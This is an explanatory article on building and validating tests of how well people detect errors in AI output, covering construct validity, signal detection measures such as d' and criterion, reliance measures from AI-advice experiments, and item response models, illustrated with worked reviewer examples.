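# Measuring how well people detect errors in AI output: building tests and judging their validity

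## What a test of error detection claims to measure

Detecting errors in AI output means correctly judging which parts are wrong and which are right. Lawyers, programmers, editors and doctors increasingly do this at work, since AI systems now write drafts, summaries and code that somebody should check before others rely on them. In a test of error detection, a person judges pieces of AI output. Some contain mistakes that the test's makers know about and often planted; the rest are correct. The score reflects how many pieces the person judges correctly. Employers want these scores for hiring and training, and safety teams want them because many plans for controlling AI systems depend on a human reviewer noticing when something is wrong.

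Figures on the AI's own accuracy do not meet the same need. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, point to a study called ChatBench, in which the accuracy of an AI alone did not predict the accuracy of a person working with it. They also report that, across many experiments, people with an AI beat people without one on average, but often fell short of whichever of the two was better alone. (The authors work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing a commercial test of AI use.)

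Suppose two reviewers, Amara and Joel, check the same ten answers from an AI system, four of which contain an error. Amara judges nine correctly and Joel six. Their employer can conclude that Amara did better on those ten answers that day. The employer would also like to conclude that she will do better next month, on contracts as well as customer emails, and with whatever model replaces the current one. Each of these further conclusions requires an assumption in addition to the two scores. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of how to measure psychological attributes, have spent some seventy years working out how to state and check such assumptions.

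### Constructs, latent abilities and reliability

To draw any conclusion about next month, the employer has to assume that something about Amara produced the nine and will still be there in a month. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a thing a construct: "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Nobody observes the attribute directly. When it is an ability, psychometricians call it latent, meaning that they infer it from a pattern of answers, usually with statistical models called item response models. A construct also implies that a person who has it will, in a given situation, act in a given way with some probability. If error detection is a construct and Amara has more of it than Joel, she should do better on answers that neither has seen.

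A gap between two people's scores might be luck. If both are equally skilled and each has a 75 per cent chance of judging any one answer correctly, their scores on ten answers will still differ by three or more about one time in five. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Classical test theory writes an observed score X as a true score T plus error E, and defines reliability as the variance of T divided by the variance of X. Adding equivalent items raises reliability. If a test has reliability ρ, one k times as long has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), so a ten-item test with a reliability of 0.5 would reach 0.8 at forty items.

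High reliability shows that the scores track something about people, but not what that something is. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on tests of AI models, gives the example of a coding test whose rankings barely change from one run to the next. Its makers took the items from a popular tutorial site, and the top models turn out to be those that had the site in their training data, so the stable scores measure memorisation. Similarly, if somebody had posted the ten answers online with their key, reviewers who had read the post would score well every time.

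### What would make the scores valid

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a test's scores as measures of the construct. Cronbach and Meehl contrasted it with two simpler methods. A tester can correlate the scores with a criterion, an outcome that everyone already trusts, or can define the whole universe of relevant items and sample from it. Both methods have problems here. An employer could compare test scores with the errors that reviewers let through at work, but the records contain only the errors that somebody found later. The universe of AI output changes with each new model, so a fair sample from it goes out of date. Cronbach and Meehl held that testers have to investigate the construct when neither a criterion nor a universe of content is fully adequate.

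Testers check whether a test measures a construct by writing down the laws that involve the construct, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, and then testing the predictions that follow. For error detection, the network might state that people who are better at it let fewer errors through at work, that practice in checking claims against sources improves it, and that it has little to do with typing speed. Any of these could turn out false, and a tester who keeps getting negative results has to give up the claim that the test measures error detection. The network also has to be public. Cronbach and Meehl imagined two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault while the other includes repressed hostility, so the same evidence convinces only one of them. Two teams could disagree in the same way over whether error detection includes noticing what the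 AI left out.

The result is a degree of validity, sometimes with rough bounds. In Cronbach and Meehl's illustration, a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which is by definition unrelated to creativity. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant. A correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity suggests, tentatively, that at least 36 per cent is relevant. The relevant share then lies between 36 and 84 per cent, and further studies would narrow the range.

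*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) treats validity as a property of the meaning people attach to test scores, not of the test itself. The professional *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last issued in 2014, take the same view; AERA and NCME, two of the American associations behind them, were still collecting members' comments on a revision in 2026. On this view, a test of error detection could support one interpretation of its scores ("finds invented citations in short summaries") but not another ("can safely supervise an AI system").

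Messick named two main threats to validity. The first, construct under-representation, occurs when a test leaves out part of the construct, as it would if every planted error were a wrong number and none were a missing warning. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when scores also depend on something outside the construct. This can make items too hard for some people, such as a good checker who reads English slowly and so scores low on long English texts. It can also make items too easy, for instance when the planted sentences differ in style from the rest and a reviewer notices. Peh and colleagues regard copying an AI's answer as a new and unusually powerful source of such easiness. In an older example from Cronbach and Meehl, which is closer to error detection, scores on a test of interpreting data reflected reasoning skill but also a habit of choosing "probably true" over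 "certainly true", whatever the item. A reviewer's readiness to flag things (the criterion, in signal detection theory) can distort a score in the same way unless the tester separates it from sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong output from right.

Messick admitted that what counts as irrelevant is open to argument. For example, skill in communicating mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of broader mathematical competence. Subject knowledge raises the same difficulty in tests of error detection. Peh and colleagues want to measure a person's contribution to work done with an AI, so they exclude subject knowledge from their construct and supply every fact the task needs. A hospital choosing someone to check AI-written discharge notes would presumably want medical knowledge to count. Either choice is defensible, but scores from the two tests would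 mean different things.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed treating validation as an argument, a chain of inferences that each need their own support. Amara's nine out of ten has to pass through four of them:

- *Scoring* takes her actual judgements to the number nine. It fails if the answer key is wrong, for example because one of the "correct" answers contains an error that nobody noticed.
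- *Generalisation* goes from these ten answers to all answers of a similar kind.
- *Extrapolation* goes from similar test items to real work, where no one has told her that there are errors to find and where she has other things to do.
- *Decision* goes from her expected work to an action, such as letting her approve AI drafts alone, sometimes under a legal duty of human oversight.

Each inference needs its own evidence. Peh and colleagues acknowledge that, for their own test, only the scoring inference and the placing of the passing standard have support, and that this support comes from simulation. They have not yet compared scores with supervisors' judgements of real work, so extrapolation so far rests on their having drawn the tasks from descriptions of actual jobs.

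Messick thought the approach useful but warned that an argument can leave things out. Kane had illustrated it with a placement test that sends students to either remedial algebra or calculus, and had worked through seven assumptions. None of them dealt with the total score, which lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. A single total on a test of error detection raises the same problem. A reviewer who catches every wrong sum but no invented sources can get the same total as one who catches every invented source but no wrong sums, and an employer who cares about invented sources could not tell from the total which reviewer catches them.

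Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, set a stricter and much shorter standard. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other attributes are irrelevant to validity under this standard, and researchers should instead study how the attribute affects the scores. For error detection, they would need to explain how a reviewer reaches a correct verdict on an answer by picking out a claim, recalling or looking up the relevant fact, noticing a mismatch and deciding that it matters. They would also need to show that high scorers score high because they do these things better.

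The existence condition is hard to meet because catching a wrong sum, an invented source and a missing warning may be separate skills. Cronbach and Meehl described a navy aptitude test that turned out to involve both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning when someone studied how people made their errors. Statistics on the scores cannot settle whether a test measures one ability or several. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that two related abilities can produce exactly the same correlations between items as one general ability with some narrower ones beside it. If "error detection" is only a label for several skills, a total score may still be a useful summary, but by the standard of Borsboom and colleagues it does not measure an attribute.

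The Stanford chapter combines the two positions by using the causal account to define validity and evidence to establish it. This seems the most workable approach for error detection too, although how much of the causal account a tester needs depends on the claim. A good correlation is enough for an employer who wants to know which of two people will make fewer mistakes this month on the same task and with the same model. A claim about future models needs more, because every correlation collected so far comes from earlier ones. Cronbach and Meehl argued in 1955 that predicting behaviour in untested situations requires a construct of some generality.

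### Three things that are not error detection

People easily confuse detecting errors with telling whether AI or a human produced the content. A reviewer who recognises that a machine wrote a paragraph still does not know whether it is true, since AI systems write plenty of correct text and people make mistakes. Peh and colleagues mark the delivered work regardless of who or what drafted it. Their reasons are that the recipient needs to know whether the work is right, that markers cannot reliably detect authorship, and that penalising AI drafts would add construct-irrelevant variance.

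Knowledge about AI is also distinct from the ability to detect its errors. Researchers have built multiple-choice tests of what AI is and how it behaves. A person can learn from a short course that language models sometimes invent facts, but Peh and colleagues observe that knowing this is not the same as catching an invented fact in one's own work under time pressure.

Many existing instruments ask people to rate their own skill instead of testing it. Of the 16 AI literacy scales in one systematic review that Peh and colleagues cite, only 3 tested performance. People can overestimate or underestimate how well they check AI output. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared self-description with behaviour in 17 AI models. The models answered questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality with moderate consistency, but their answers did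 not match what they did when writing reference letters, recommending neighbourhoods or giving advice. For sexism and racism, the correlation was in some cases negative. This is not evidence about human reviewers, but it shows that a test taker can answer a questionnaire fairly consistently and still behave quite differently.

### The assumption of a stable ability

Most of what the employer hopes to say about Amara assumes that she has a single level of error-detection ability, which stays the same when the date, the task and the AI system change. Psychometric models usually make this assumption by giving each person a single number and each item its own fixed properties. The assumption is fairly safe for a vocabulary test over a few months, because the words stay the same.

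The errors in AI output depend on the version of the system and the material it works on, and small changes can shift them. On one task that Peh and colleagues built, a commercial model left a certain fault in its reply in 9 of 10 runs. After they added six facts to the materials, which made no difference to the human part of the task, the fault appeared in 4 of 10. The runs were few, but the model was the same throughout. A new model could change the errors far more, so Peh and colleagues treat a test with a new model as a different version of the test. Amara may have learned which errors the present system tends to make and find that this knowledge is of little use with its successor.

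The task can change while the AI stays the same. Older research on performance tests found that a person's performance on one task only weakly predicts their performance on another, so a score depends heavily on which tasks the person gets. For example, Joel may beat Amara on contracts because he has legal training.

Amara will change too. She may get better with practice, or come to trust the system and read less carefully. Cronbach and Meehl did not regard such change as a defect in a test. They wrote that whether stable scores are a good sign depends on the theory of the construct. Suppose a course on checking sources raises her score. If she also misses fewer errors at work, a valid test should show that improvement. If only her score rises, the course has just taught her how to do well on the test. An unchanged score can also be worrying. If the theory is that detection depends on knowing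 how a system usually behaves, a score that stays the same when a very different system arrives suggests that the test is measuring something else, perhaps a general readiness to flag errors.

In ordinary use, these changes happen at the same time. Suppose Amara takes a second test in the spring, on new answers from an updated model, and scores seven. She may have become less careful, the new model's errors may be harder to see, or the new questions may fall outside what she knows, and the score is consistent with all three. Giving her the original ten answers again would hold the task and the AI fixed, but she may remember them.

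## Telling skill at detection from general suspicion

A reviewer who flags every sentence an AI writes will catch every error, so a test that counts only the errors caught gives this reviewer full marks. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes the same flaw in memory research. If people study 25 faces and the experimenter then shows them only those 25, someone who claims to recognise every face scores 100 per cent, whether or not they remember any. Researchers still often make this mistake.

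Including correct items in the test and scoring accuracy, the share of all items that a reviewer judges correctly, penalises indiscriminate flagging. But accuracy also depends on how much of the output is wrong. Suppose Ana catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 30 per cent of correct output, while Ben catches 50 per cent of errors and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of correct output. On a test where half the items are wrong, Ana scores higher, with an accuracy of 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 70 = 75 per cent to Ben's 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 95 = 72.5 per cent. Errors are usually rarer at work. If a tenth of the output there is wrong, Ben scores higher, with 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 95 = 90.5 per cent to Ana's 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 70 = 71 per cent.

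Ben now scores far higher, although neither of them has changed. The order flips when about 45 per cent of the output is wrong, so the test's makers determine who scores higher when they choose the mix of items. A high accuracy score can also reflect little or no skill. When a tenth of the output is wrong, someone who never flags anything is right 90 per cent of the time, which is only half a percentage point below Ben's score.

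### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory treats each judgement as a decision based on uncertain evidence. Every item gives the reviewer a weaker or stronger impression that something is wrong. Errors tend to give a stronger impression than correct statements, but the two overlap, so a true but surprising statistic may look more suspicious than a well-written invention. The reviewer flags an item when the impression exceeds some threshold, called the criterion.

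The hit rate, H, is the share of errors that exceed the criterion, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct items that do. A more suspicious reviewer has a lower criterion and therefore gets more hits and more false alarms. A reviewer can get both more hits and fewer false alarms only by becoming better at telling errors from correct output.

The simplest version of the theory assumes that the impressions from correct items and from errors follow two normal (bell-shaped) curves of the same width. Sensitivity, or d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations:

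d' = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, namely the point that has that proportion of the curve below it. Ben's hit rate gives z(0.5) = 0 and his false-alarm rate gives z(0.05) = −1.64, so his d' is 1.64. Ana's is 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37. A reviewer who cannot tell errors from correct output at all has a d' of 0. The criterion has a number of its own:

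c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The value of c is 0 for someone who favours neither answer, negative for someone who flags readily and positive for someone who is reluctant to flag. Ana's c is −0.16 and Ben's is 0.82.

On these figures, Ben is better at separating errors from correct output, and Ana catches more errors because she flags more of everything. If Ben relaxed his criterion until he flagged 30 per cent of correct output, as Ana does, he should catch 87 per cent of errors, compared with her 80 per cent. If Ana tightened hers until she flagged only 5 per cent of correct output, as Ben does, she should catch 39 per cent of errors, compared with his 50 per cent. Their d' values also imply that if each were shown one wrong answer and one correct answer side by side, Ana would pick out the wrong one 83 per cent of the time and Ben 88 per cent.

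Accuracy can also suggest a difference in skill where there is hardly any. In Wixted's example, one person has 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms, and another has 98 per cent hits and 50 per cent false alarms. On a test with equal numbers of each kind of item, their accuracies are 84 and 74 per cent, yet both have a d' of about 2. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, a common shortcut, does not solve the problem. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists this difference among the scores that mix sensitivity with bias. The subtraction gives Ana 50 points and Ben 45, the same order as accuracy on a balanced test.

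An employer who knows whether sensitivity or criterion has changed can choose the right remedy. For example, quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this is usually because the inspectors' criterion changes, and this finding has led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity.

A training course on errors may also simply teach people to be suspicious. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports on a course in recognising AI-generated images, a different task from error detection but one open to the same analysis. The trainers showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which might have taught them to call everything AI-generated. After the course, the analysts were better at telling the two kinds of image apart, with d'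 up by 0.36 (p = 0.003). Their c had moved 0.12 towards answering "AI-generated". That shift could be due to chance (p = 0.23), though a slight rise in suspicion remains possible.

The formula for d' fails when either rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This is common in short tests, where a careful reviewer may have no false alarms. Peh and colleagues use the log-linear correction, which adds a half to the number of hits and one to the number of wrong items, and does the same for false alarms and clean (correct) items. Someone who flags none of ten clean items then has a false-alarm rate of 0.5/11, or about 4.5 per cent. Testers should correct everyone's rates, not only the extreme ones, to treat all reviewers the same. The correction also caps the score. A perfect reviewer gets a d' of 3.38 on a test with ten wrong and ten clean items, and 5.16 on a test with a hundred of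 each, so near-perfect scores from tests of different lengths are not comparable.

### How precise d' is

Ben's lead of 0.28 could still be luck. If a test has m wrong items and n clean ones, the usual approximation to the sampling variance of d', which Gourevitch and Galanter published in 1967, is

Var(d') ≈ H(1 − H) / (m φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n φ(z(F))²)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The standard error is the square root of this variance. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, apply the approximation to a simulated organisation whose staff happen to have exactly Ben's rates. With 100 wrong and 100 clean items, the standard error is about 0.25. Adding 300 more clean items lowers it to 0.16, because about three-quarters of the variance came from the clean items. Rare false alarms are hard to estimate, and near the end of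 the curve a small change in the rate makes a large change in z.

Ana's standard error on the same 200 items is about 0.19. If chance affects their scores independently, the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.31, which is larger than the difference itself, so the test cannot show which of them is better at detection. Even if their true values were 1.37 and 1.64, Ana would score higher in nearly one repeat of the test in five. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each of them would have to judge about 1,000 wrong items and 1,000 clean ones.

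With ten items of each kind, the formula gives standard errors of 0.78 for Ben and 0.61 for Ana, but it is unreliable for a test this short. It depends on the observed rates varying smoothly and only slightly around the true ones, and with ten clean items Ben's false-alarm rate can only be 0, 10, 20 per cent and so on. He has a 60 per cent chance of flagging none of them, in which case his uncorrected d' is infinite. With the correction, five hits and no false alarms give him a d' of 1.69, and a single false alarm lowers it to 1.10. Computing the exact probability of every combination of hits and false alarms is safer. Peh and colleagues, whose checking tasks each contain only a few errors, recommend estimating sensitivity across several tasks.

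### Checking the equal-variance assumption

All of these figures assume that the two curves have the same width. This is doubtful for AI output, because some errors are glaring and others barely noticeable, so the impressions errors make on a reviewer may well vary more than those made by correct statements. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption "particularly suspect". If it is false, a reviewer's d' changes with the criterion, even when the reviewer's ability to tell errors from correct output stays the same. Verdicts of "wrong" or "correct" alone cannot show whether the assumption holds, because they give only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate per person.

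Confidence ratings yield several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates from one sitting. Suppose reviewers rate every item from 1 (certainly correct) to 6 (certainly wrong). The tester first counts only the sixes as flags, then the fives and sixes, and so on down the scale, which gives five pairs. A plot of the hit rates against the false-alarm rates is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. If the curves for errors and correct items are both normal, the points should fall on a straight line after conversion with z. The slope equals the width of the curve for correct items divided by the width of the curve for errors, so a slope of 1 means equal widths. Gan and Gan advise replacing d' with an unequal-variance index when the slope differs from 1. Another option is the area under the ROC, which Stanislaw and Todorov recommend as a measure of sensitivity. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to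 1 for perfect performance.

The answer to this question determines whether Ana or Ben is the better detector. After conversion with z, the line through their two points has a slope of 0.75. If that were the true slope for both of them, their impressions of errors would spread a third wider than their impressions of correct items, and they would be equally sensitive and differ only in their criteria. If the true slope were lower than 0.75, Ana would be the better detector.

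Ben's ratings could help to settle this. Suppose that counting his "probably wrong" ratings as flags raises his false alarm rate to 30 per cent. He should then catch 87 per cent of errors if the widths are equal, or 80 per cent, the same as Ana, if the slope is 0.75. His answers to 100 wrong items would hardly distinguish the two, because a hit rate near 80 per cent on that many items has a standard error of four points. Testers therefore usually need ratings from many reviewers to estimate the slope.

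### Where the criterion should be

How suspicious a reviewer should be depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Peh and colleagues give the rule that maximises expected value. A reviewer should flag an item when the impression it makes is at least β* times as likely to come from an error as from a correct item, where

β* = (share of items correct / share wrong) × (loss from a needless flag / loss from a missed error)

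Each loss is the difference in value between judging that kind of item correctly and judging it wrongly. If the two curves have equal widths, the best criterion is c = ln(β*) / d'.

Suppose that a tenth of the output is wrong, a missed error costs £200 and a needless flag costs £10 of somebody's time. Then β* is 9 × 10/200 = 0.45, so the best policy is to flag readily. In every 100 items, Ana misses two errors and makes 27 needless flags, which costs £670. Ben misses five errors and makes four or five needless flags, which costs about £1,045. The employer is currently better off with Ana. But if each moved to their best criterion, Ana's cost would fall only to £620 and Ben's would fall to about £520. Ben would then catch 90 per cent of errors and flag 37 per cent of correct output.

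An employer who rewarded accuracy would push Ben in the opposite direction. A missed error and a needless flag lower accuracy equally, so with a tenth of the output wrong, he would reach his maximum accuracy of about 92 per cent by catching only 30 per cent of the errors.

People can often change their criterion without gaining any skill. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. They also report that doctors who read the same X-rays differently differed partly in their criteria. Radiologists were then instructed to go through all the images once with a low criterion, then look again at the ones they had picked out, using a high criterion. In Gan and Gan's simulation, letting false alarms rise from 5 to 20 per cent raises detection from 50 to 79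 per cent with no change in capability. To set a pass mark, a safety team can also work backwards from the detection rate and false-alarm rate it needs to the required d'.

A test should therefore report d' and c separately. Peh and colleagues instead require candidates to meet two separate objectives to pass their checking tasks, catching the errors and leaving correct content alone. They place true but surprising statements next to the errors, so a candidate who changes everything that looks odd fails. This removes the reward for suspicion, but a candidate who fails because they missed errors could still have either low sensitivity or a high criterion.

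### Measures from studies of AI advice

Much of the evidence on how people handle AI mistakes comes from experiments in which a person typically makes a decision, sees the AI's recommendation and then decides again. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using signal detection theory to study how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs, but many researchers use other measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and counted the measures in each. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives exact formulas for several of them. The last column of the table shows what a person would score by accepting every recommendation unread.

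| Measure | What it counts | Experiments using it, of 22 | Score for accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct final decisions, out of all decisions | 16 | The AI's own accuracy |
| Over-reliance | Acceptance of wrong advice | 13 | 100% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to the right answer, where the person began wrong and the AI was right | 10 | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right answers kept, where the person began right and the AI was wrong | 9 | 0% |
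| Under-reliance | Rejection of correct advice | 8 | 0% |
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the AI's, out of all decisions | 8 | 100% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer, out of initial disagreements | 8 | 100% |

Agreement and switching rates measure how often people defer to the AI, whether or not it is right. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 249 people answered logic questions with advice from an AI that was right on four of every six. People who had underestimated their own scores switched to the AI's answer in 50 per cent of disagreements, about as often as people who had estimated their scores accurately (53 per cent). But when their own answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the underestimators kept their answer 67 per cent of the time, and the accurate estimators 41 per cent.

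RSR captures that difference, but it has to be read alongside RAIR, since anyone can get a perfect RSR by ignoring the AI. Together they give the two rates needed to compute d' and c. They are more useful for comparing groups than for scoring individuals, because each set of six questions had only two wrong recommendations, so one person's RSR for a set rested on two decisions at most.

Accuracy is as misleading in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) as it was for Ana and Ben. The researchers asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, and gave them advice from an AI that was right for 75 per cent of the cars. Some people saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. People decided correctly in 61.8 per cent of cases with the plain display and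 66.9 per cent with the fuller one. This increase alone does not show that the fuller display helped people to spot bad advice, though Mishra and colleagues' name for the share of correct decisions, "appropriate reliance", might suggest that it did.

People with the full display accepted correct advice more often than people with the plain one (77.4 per cent against 67.8) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4 per cent against 43.8). If an override counts as a flag, d' is 0.31 with the plain display and 0.38 with the full one, a gap of about half its standard error. The criterion differs much more, rising from 0.31 with the plain display to 0.56 with the full one. The main difference was that people with the full display were more willing to accept the AI's advice, and because that advice was usually right, they were more accurate. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 75 per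 cent, more than any group achieved.

Papers that use signal detection theory can define its terms in opposite ways. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, including diagnoses of skin cancer and judgements of news headlines. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they adopted 34 per cent of its correct advice and rejected 80 per cent of its wrong advice. Berger and colleagues call accepting correct advice a "hit" and accepting wrong advice a "false alarm". This gives a hit rate of 34 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent and a c of about 0.63, which indicates reluctance to accept advice. In error detection, a hit is the rejection of something wrong. The same decisions then give a hit rate of 80 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 66 per cent and a c of about −0.63, which indicates readiness to flag errors.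 Only d' is the same under both definitions, at about 0.43.

That figure suggests that people were poor at telling good advice from bad once they had disagreed with it. It can't be compared with Ana's 1.37 or Ben's 1.64, because Berger and colleagues calculated the rates behind it only from cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's. If a reviewer accepts an invented citation as real, they have missed an error without disagreeing with the AI, so that error would not enter the calculation. The figure is also an average, and item response models can estimate how much individuals differ in their deference.

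## Estimating ability with item response theory

Suppose Amara finds seven of ten well-hidden errors and Joel finds eight of ten glaring ones. Joel has the higher total, but he had the easier test. Comparing their d' values would also be misleading, since d' rises when errors are easier to see. Item response theory (IRT) addresses this by using which items each person got right to estimate people's ability and the items' difficulty together. It can then compare Amara with Joel if enough other people have judged items from both sets.

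### People and items on one scale

The simplest model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, places people and items on the same scale. Each person has an ability θ, each item has a difficulty b, and the chance of success, P, depends only on the distance between them:

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θ − b)])

Someone whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds on it half the time. The success rate is 73 per cent for someone one unit above that difficulty and 27 per cent for someone one unit below. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects these rates, so the zero point is arbitrary. Testers often set it at the average ability of the people they tested.

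This one-parameter model assumes that every item separates strong reviewers from weak ones equally well, which is unlikely for errors in AI output. Noticing a wrong sum probably depends on how carefully someone checks. Noticing an obscure wrong date may depend mostly on whether they happen to know the right one. The two-parameter model therefore gives each item a discrimination, a, as well as a difficulty:

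P = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

Suppose an item in which reviewers must point out the false sentence in a paragraph has a discrimination of 1.2 and a difficulty of 0.5. A reviewer with an ability of 0 has a 1 / (1 + exp[0.6]), or 35 per cent, chance of success, and a reviewer with an ability of 1 has a 65 per cent chance. If the discrimination were only 0.3, their chances would be 46 and 54 per cent, and the item would barely distinguish between them.

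In this model, the chance of success approaches zero for the weakest reviewers, so the model suits items that people rarely get right by blind guessing. Where guessing or an AI's help can succeed, a third parameter sets a minimum chance of success above zero.

The choice between the models also affects scoring. Under the one-parameter model, everyone with the same total on the same items gets the same ability estimate. Under the two-parameter model, a correct answer counts for more on an item with higher discrimination, so two people with equal totals can get different estimates.

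The precision of an ability estimate depends on how much information the items provide. An item's information at a given ability is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the chance of success is 50%. The example item provides 1.44 × 0.25 = 0.36 for a person whose ability equals its difficulty. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total. Twenty-five such items provide 9 units, so the standard error is about 0.33. For a reviewer two units below the difficulty, who will fail nearly all of them, it is 0.60. Computerised adaptive tests avoid items that provide so little information by choosing each next item to suit the current estimate of the person's ability.

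If abilities in the group have a standard deviation of 1, a standard error of 0.33 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.9. Even so, the reviewers at abilities 0 and 1 would differ by only about two standard errors of the difference, although the more able reviewer is nearly twice as likely to succeed on every item.

Real items are often weaker than the one in this example. Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias*, analysed 539 quiz questions, most of them true-or-false, from the live sessions of an online internship programme. The median discrimination was 0.65. A test would need about 85 such items to reach a standard error of 0.33. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), researchers fitted the two-parameter model to people's attempts to tell AI-generated music from human music. The average discrimination was 0.016 for randomly matched pairs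 of songs and 0.024 for similar ones. Even at the higher figure, a test would need more than 60,000 items for the same precision. The model had detected practically no measurable ability, and the researchers switched to a different kind of analysis.

These standard errors also assume that the tester knows the values of a and b, which are estimated from an earlier group of test takers. *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026), a simulation study of a model that also uses response times, treats 500 people as a demanding but realistic minimum for estimating them. Adding items makes each person's score more precise but does little to improve the item estimates. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026), Jiang, Kwon and colleagues ran 18,000 simulated conditions based on AI benchmarks, where the test takers are AI models. Some fast estimation methods gave unreliable item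 estimates and rankings when there were few test takers or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. A firm with forty reviewers, half of them lawyers, would have both problems, although its test would have far fewer items than a benchmark.

### Several errors in one document

Both models assume local independence, which means that among people of the same ability, success on one item is unrelated to success on another. Errors in the same document are likely to violate this assumption, because a reviewer's knowledge of the subject and tiredness while reading affect their chance of catching each one. Catching one invented citation may also prompt a reviewer to check the others.

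If the tester ignores the correlation between errors in the same document, the scores look more precise than they are. Suppose the 25 items are five errors in each of five documents, and that among people of equal ability, success on two errors in the same document correlates at 0.2. The variance of the ability estimate is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times what the formula gives. The standard error is 0.45 instead of 0.33, and the 25 errors provide only as much information as 14 independent ones.

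Peh and colleagues recommend treating items that share material as one unit, called a testlet. A tester could score each document from 0 to 5 and fit a model for graded scores, but this discards information about which errors a reviewer caught. Alternatively, the tester could keep the separate items and replace θ with θ + g, where g is how much better or worse than usual this person does on this document. Using short documents with one error each avoids the problem but makes the test less like real work, where a reviewer may have to find three errors in a forty-page report.

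### Whether wrong items and clean items need separate abilities

A model with a single θ may not suit error detection, because it assumes that people who are good at catching errors are also good at leaving correct output alone. Evidence from a similar task suggests that these two abilities can differ. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* (Maertens, Götz and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which people judge whether news headlines are real or fake. The real headlines came from news outlets, and GPT-2, an early language model, wrote the fake ones. When 409 people judged 100 headlines, two main factors emerged, one linked to the real headlines and the other to the fake ones.

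The two factors were almost unrelated. In a sample of 3,479 Americans who took the 20-item version, a model with a general ability behind both factors fit barely better than one with two uncorrelated factors (χ² fell from 1,027.2 to 1,021.9). This may be partly because Maertens and colleagues chose items using a method that keeps the factors uncorrelated, and excluded headlines strongly linked to both. But they had also predicted a weak correlation, because skill at telling real from fake should raise it and a general tendency to believe or doubt headlines should lower it.

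Signal detection theory makes this prediction exact. Rearranging the formulas for d' and c gives

z(share of errors caught) = d'/2 − c

z(share of clean items left alone) = d'/2 + c

If sensitivity and criterion vary independently across people, the correlation between the two transformed shares is

[Var(d'/2) − Var(c)] / [Var(d'/2) + Var(c)]

A correlation of 1 would mean everyone is equally suspicious. A correlation near 0 would mean people differ about as much in suspicion as in skill, which would make a single "ability" score hard to interpret.

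The remedy is to give each person two abilities, θ_W for wrong items and θ_C for clean ones. Each item keeps its own a and b, and the two-parameter formula uses the ability that matches the item's type. The tester estimates these values together with the correlation between the two abilities across people. Half the sum of the abilities is then a measure of skill, and half their difference is a measure of suspicion. In the earlier example, Ana, who caught more errors but flagged more of everything, would have the higher θ_W, and Ben the higher θ_C.

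If a tester fits a single ability anyway, it will mostly reflect whichever kind of item dominates the test. Items of the other kind may then have discriminations that are near zero or even negative. A negative discrimination means that people with higher estimated ability do worse on the item, so finding one on clean items suggests that the score partly measures how readily people suspect errors.

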